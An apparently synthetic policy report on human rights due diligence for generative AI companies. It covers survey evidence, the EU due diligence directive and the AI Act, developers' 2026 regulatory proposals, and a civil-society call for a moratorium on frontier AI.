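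Evidence from other industries suggests that companies with good policies often have weak practices. *What do three recent corporate human rights benchmarks tell us* (Cole, 2026), written for the Centre, compares recent scores. US food and drink companies scored highest on commitments and governance concerning forced labour, yet averaged just 17 out of 100 for their overall efforts. In a separate benchmark of about 100 companies in high-risk industries, US companies averaged 34.1 out of 100 for due diligence, against 51.8 for companies from Britain and four other European countries. These benchmarks depend on what companies disclose, so differences in reporting may explain part of the gap.

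In its April 2026 survey, the Centre tried to find out what companies were doing in practice, beyond their written policies. Five of the 13 companies that replied had cut human rights staff. Because the other 41 did not reply, the total could be anywhere from 5 to 46 of the 54 companies, or between 9 and 85 per cent.

Companies with good news may have been keener to reply, even anonymously. The Centre's parallel survey of people who had left or lost human rights jobs probably has the opposite bias, since such people are more likely to come from companies that were cutting those jobs. Of the 11 who had worked for US companies, eight said their former employer had reduced its human rights staff by more than 20 per cent. One person laid off by an American technology company described the new approach as "More compliance, less 'go beyond'".

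The Centre admits that headcount is an imperfect measure. At least one company told it that engineers and operations staff now watch for human rights risks. That could be a sign of success or an excuse for cuts, and an outsider has no good way to tell which. But the five companies that reported cuts belong to a group whose core policies had hardly changed, so a policy can evidently stay in place while fewer people are left to carry it out.

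Only a minority of technology companies have reached even the stage of publishing an AI policy. The World Benchmarking Alliance's *Tech sector progress on AI accountability threatens to stall* covers 200 of them:

- 77 published AI principles.
- 41 included respect for human rights in those principles.
- 24 explained how they govern AI internally.
- None showed that it had carried out comprehensive human rights impact assessments of its AI systems.

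Some companies may have done such an assessment despite the zero. The Alliance judges companies by public evidence, and both Google and Meta say that they carry out impact assessments. Companies may also keep the results private because an honest assessment lists harms that a plaintiff could use. But the Alliance found that companies claiming to do assessments rarely disclosed what the assessments covered, which groups were affected or what the results were. This is stronger evidence than an unanswered letter, because it covers 200 companies and does not depend on whether they replied. It supports the Centre's complaint that companies do not show their human rights work, but it does not establish how much of that work they do.

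The Alliance says that only one published assessment comes close to its standard, and Microsoft commissioned it under pressure from shareholders. Open MIC, a shareholder advocacy group, recounts in *Microsoft's 2023 HRIA Misses the Mark on Expectations for the Tech Sector* that the shareholders withdrew a resolution after Microsoft agreed in October 2021 to commission and publish an independent study. For the study, the law firm Foley Hoag examined Microsoft's licensing of cloud services and AI to American police forces and immigration authorities. Open MIC concluded that the study fell short of the Guiding Principles. The study also did not cover the chatbots that Microsoft offers to the public.

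## What the Centre recommends, and whether the law should require it

The Centre has made recommendations on generative AI in several publications. In *Silicon Shadows*, their 2023 study, Amnesty International USA and the Centre wrote that developers and investors must both carry out human rights due diligence on generative AI. Under the Guiding Principles, a developer also needs a public human rights policy approved at the company's most senior level, and it must start due diligence before release and continue for as long as people use the product. A fund must start its due diligence before it invests.

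Other recommendations come from the Centre's work on technology companies in general. *Accusations and actions* asks them to answer allegations and listen to the people affected. *Retreat or respect* argues that companies need to extend their due diligence. The Centre says that surveillance technology sellers' routine assurances that they sell only to democracies have not prevented harm, and that only 7 per cent of the world's population lives in a liberal democracy.

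The Centre's advice to governments in *Retreat or respect* is less specific. The Centre defends binding rules, including the EU's Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive, which it still calls a landmark even though lawmakers cut it heavily.

### The case for a legal duty

The argument for legal requirements starts from companies' record on voluntary commitments. In 2023, major technology firms promised to follow voluntary commitments until formal regulation arrived, and to help create a legal regime for generative AI. The Centre now sees a shift in the industry's attitude, and cites accusations that companies are pressing the EU to "water down" its AI Act. Companies can also withdraw their own pledges, as Google did with its pledge on AI weapons.

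The Centre complains that "multiple voluntary and mandatory efforts" have failed to stop people using technology against civic freedoms. If mandatory efforts have failed too, passing a law is not enough, and someone also has to enforce it.

Liability is one way to do that, because it lets the people harmed sue the company themselves. In April 2022 the Centre invited the appliance maker Dyson to respond to allegations of forced labour, and Dyson did not reply. The company settled in February 2026, after a UK court allowed the workers' lawsuit to proceed. French judges have also found the cosmetics group Yves Rocher liable for harm linked to its operations in Turkey, the first such ruling against a French company over abuses abroad. The Yves Rocher case was brought under France's due diligence law, while the Dyson workers sued under ordinary civil law.

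A claim over a chatbot would be harder to win. A voter who missed a registration deadline would have to show that the chatbot gave the wrong date, that the developer should have caught the error, and that the voter would otherwise have registered in time. A due diligence law would help mostly with showing that the developer should have caught the error, since a developer that never tested its chatbot's answers on voting would have a poor defence.

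A duty to look for risks may also stay useful for longer than a list of banned products. The European Commission's first draft of the AI Act, in April 2021, had no rules for general-purpose models like the one behind ChatGPT, and lawmakers had to add them during the negotiations. A general duty to find and address harm could have covered ChatGPT on the day of its release, if the size threshold had been low enough to include OpenAI, which then had only a few hundred employees.

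### The case against, and the lobbying

A broad due diligence duty can keep up with technology, but its breadth also makes it hard to know when a company has done enough. Business opponents of such laws argue that checking long chains of suppliers and customers is expensive, and that nobody can say in advance how much checking will satisfy a court. They also object to overlap, since a developer in Europe may already have to assess similar risks under data protection law, the Digital Services Act and the AI Act, and could have to produce a fourth assessment that largely repeats the others.

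Many companies therefore prefer voluntary commitments or rules written specifically for AI. They can argue that customers punish bad behaviour without any law, and the Centre itself cites a reported 295 per cent increase in ChatGPT uninstalls after OpenAI's agreement with the US military. But that pressure works only when the public finds out about the behaviour, and the people a product harms may not be its customers.

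In Europe, the objections about cost largely prevailed. Giovanni Strampelli, a law professor at Bocconi University, examines the 2026 revision of the directive in the context of a wider agenda to simplify EU law, according to Legal Theory Blog's *Strampelli on the Omnibus I Directive and the EU Sustainable Finance Trilemma* (2026). Officials justified the cuts as relief for small and medium-sized firms, according to Engelbrecht-Bogdanov's *By invitation only* (2026), a press release from the anti-corruption group Transparency International EU.

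This justification only partly fits the changes. The original directive did not apply directly to small firms, and would have affected them mainly through requests for information from their larger customers. Lawmakers did limit those requests, as Van den Berghe, Riccardi and colleagues (2026) note in *Corporate Environmental and Climate Due Diligence and Reporting in the EU*. But exempting companies with several thousand employees mostly helps large companies. In the full report behind the press release, Kergueno, Schmoland and colleagues (2026) found that the Commission had relied on limited, closed-door consultations that over-represented large corporations and companies linked to US interests.

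The Centre's evidence of lobbying against the directive mainly concerns oil companies. It cites the Dutch research group SOMO, which reported from leaked documents that 11 companies, mostly American fossil fuel firms such as Chevron and ExxonMobil, had worked together to undermine the directive. The Centre says technology companies lobby around the world on AI, privacy, data centres and the rights of platform workers, and that they are unusually successful because they control the networks through which people debate such laws. This evidence does not show that AI developers caused the cuts to the directive.

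Businesses were also divided. In January 2025 a group of companies including Unilever, Nestlé and Mars, none of which builds generative AI, urged the Commission not to reopen the directive. They argued that reopening it would itself create legal uncertainty.

### What EU law requires

The amending law, Omnibus I, appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 26 February 2026, according to ACTMedia's *Fewer Companies Must Report Under CSRD, but ESG Data Isn’t Going Away* (2026). The directive now covers EU companies with more than 5,000 employees and a worldwide turnover above €1.5 billion, and foreign companies with a turnover above €1.5 billion in the EU. Member states have until July 2028 to write it into national law, and companies must comply from July 2029, so in late 2026 it does not yet bind any developer.

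Once it applies, large companies will have to carry out due diligence on human rights and the environment, and remedy harm they cause. National authorities will be able to fine them. But the revision removed Article 29(1), which had required every member state to let victims sue over breaches. In *The King is Dead, Long Live the King*, Rühl (2026) argues that states should provide for civil liability anyway and make sure victims can seek damages in European courts.

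The directive also fits generative AI badly. It covers a company's own operations, its subsidiaries and its suppliers, but on the customer side it covers little beyond the transport, storage and distribution of products. If a developer sells a model to a news site that removes the warnings, any resulting harm probably falls outside the developer's duty. Investment funds are exempt, so the directive would not have required the venture capital funds in *Silicon Shadows* to do the due diligence they lacked. Microsoft might have to examine OpenAI as a supplier of the models in its products, but not as an investment.

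The AI Act assigns different duties to developers, which it calls providers, and to deployers, the organisations that use an AI system in their work.

| | Developers | Deployers |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose models | Document the model, inform companies that build on it, respect copyright and summarise the training data | No general duty to assess the model |
| The most powerful models | Also test for and reduce large-scale risks, report serious incidents and secure the model | No general duty to assess the model |
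| High-risk uses, such as hiring and credit | Manage risks to health, safety and fundamental rights throughout the system's life | Follow the instructions, assign competent human overseers and monitor the system; some must also assess its effect on fundamental rights |
| AI-generated media | Mark the output so that software can detect it | Disclose deepfakes |

The duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025, and the Commission's power to fine their developers followed a year later. Under the 2024 text, most duties for high-risk systems were to start in August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them, to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring and credit, so the original date may no longer apply.

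The Act requires developers of the most powerful models to assess large-scale risks, including foreseeable harm to fundamental rights, which is fairly close to the first two steps of due diligence. Its closest equivalent to a human rights impact assessment is a fundamental rights assessment that only certain deployers must do, mainly public bodies, private providers of public services, and firms that use AI for credit scoring or for life and health insurance. A news site that runs a general chatbot would not normally have to do this assessment. The Act also does not require developers to consult the people affected or answer the Centre's letters.

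### What developers asked for in 2026

By the autumn of 2026 the largest American developers were asking for some regulation. *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues, 2026) compared the positions of five of them, taking Microsoft's from a 2023 document.

| Developer | Control over releases | Outside checks and disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A new agency with power to test the most advanced models and block dangerous ones | Independent assessors, possibly assigned at random; protection for whistleblowers |
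| OpenAI | A stronger federal testing centre, with no stated view on whether it could halt a release | Independent audits, public safety frameworks and incident reports |
| Google | Developers certify their own models to an industry-funded body under government supervision | Annual audits, at first of whether a company followed its own process |
| Microsoft | Licences for powerful models and for the data centres that train them | Testing as a condition of the licence; annual transparency reports |
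| Meta | No review before release; the government would get partly trained models and technical staff during training | No proposal for external audits |

As Pielemeier and colleagues summarise them, none of the five positions includes a legal duty to carry out human rights due diligence. The agency Anthropic proposes would block models that pose a significant risk of catastrophic harm, but a chatbot that misinforms one country's voters might never pose such a risk. OpenAI's and Google's proposals would cover a wider range of risks. A company could pass the audit Google proposes by following its own process, even if that process protects nobody.

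Several of these companies also helped to write the voluntary Dumfries House Principles, which grew out of a meeting King Charles held in Scotland in September. According to the Ditchley Foundation's *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026), participants from Google DeepMind, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon contributed to the ten principles, published on 4 December. Under the principles, AI should be "safe, honest and transparent by design", and developers should address "potential existential risks" (quoted in ABC News, *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil principles*, 2026). Humans should stay accountable where the stakes are highest, and society should share AI's benefits and burdens fairly (summarised in Constantin, *King Charles’s AI summit produces 10 principles for human-centred AI*, 2026).

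In *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, LaCasse calls the companies signatories but says it is unclear whether the principles bind them. The Ditchley Foundation calls them only contributors and says the aim is not to prescribe a regulatory system. Its announcement does not mention due diligence, public reporting or remedy. The Centre could ask a company whether it had carried out an impact assessment and get a yes or no, but it would be much harder to tell whether a company had failed to be "honest by design".

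The White House has been more concrete. LaCasse reports that commitments developers made in September require them to set up internal safety teams and arrange outside evaluations by 31 December 2026, though nobody has said what happens to a company that misses the deadline.

### The call for a moratorium

On 29 September 2026 a group of civil society organisations demanded an immediate global moratorium on frontier AI, meaning advanced or autonomous models that could cause severe or widespread harm. The Centre published the call as *60+ civil society organisations and experts call for a global moratorium*. The signatories include the Nigerian press freedom group Media Rights Agenda and other members of IFEX, an international network of free expression organisations. A day later the Centre ran an opinion piece titled *A global moratorium is the only path to avoid AI apocalypse*. The Centre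 also publishes companies' replies, so publishing these texts does not by itself make either one the Centre's own position.

People in the AI industry had already raised the possibility of a slowdown, which gave the signatories an opening. In July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had asked the US government to help build the means to slow AI development if necessary, as Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a coordinated slowdown, and Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman publicly backed him, according to the Deccan Chronicle's *UN Calls for 'Urgent Action' To Rein In AI* (2026).

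The signatories took this as an admission that AI was advancing faster than its safeguards. In the text reproduced in Media Rights Agenda's *MRA Joins IFEX Members, Experts in Call for Global Moratorium* (2026), they argue that companies return to rapid development after every warning while governments go on discussing future rules. They also point to present harms, such as mass fraud, surveillance, misinformation and the loss of entry-level jobs. They would keep the moratorium in place until governments and companies meet five conditions:

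- Independent assessors certify advanced models before release, against international safety and human rights standards.
- Companies disclose their safety spending, serious incidents and failed tests.
- Companies carry out compulsory human rights and environmental due diligence, with civil and criminal liability for firms and their executives.
- Governments ban capabilities that nobody can reliably control.
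- Strict controls apply to AI in critical sectors such as health and finance.

The demand for a moratorium goes much further than the Centre's questions of March 2024, which assumed that investment would continue. Investors would have to stop financing frontier AI and press the companies they own to stop too, and due diligence would be only one of the conditions for resuming work. The demand is also stronger than the one 21 governments and the European Commission made the same month, which was for mandatory testing and possibly an international oversight body (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*).

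Critics of a moratorium mainly argue that it would hold back those who obey it and delay the benefits of AI. According to Pielemeier and colleagues, Meta argues that delaying a release "even by a month" could make the United States lose its lead. When others proposed a six-month pause in 2023, the computer scientist Andrew Ng called it "a terrible idea" (Fortune, 2023).

The signatories also want a binding international agreement, which would resolve Meta's objection if the United States and China both joined and inspectors could verify that they had stopped. But the signatories want the moratorium to begin immediately, while governments are still negotiating that agreement. The first countries to stop would run the risk that Meta describes until the others followed.
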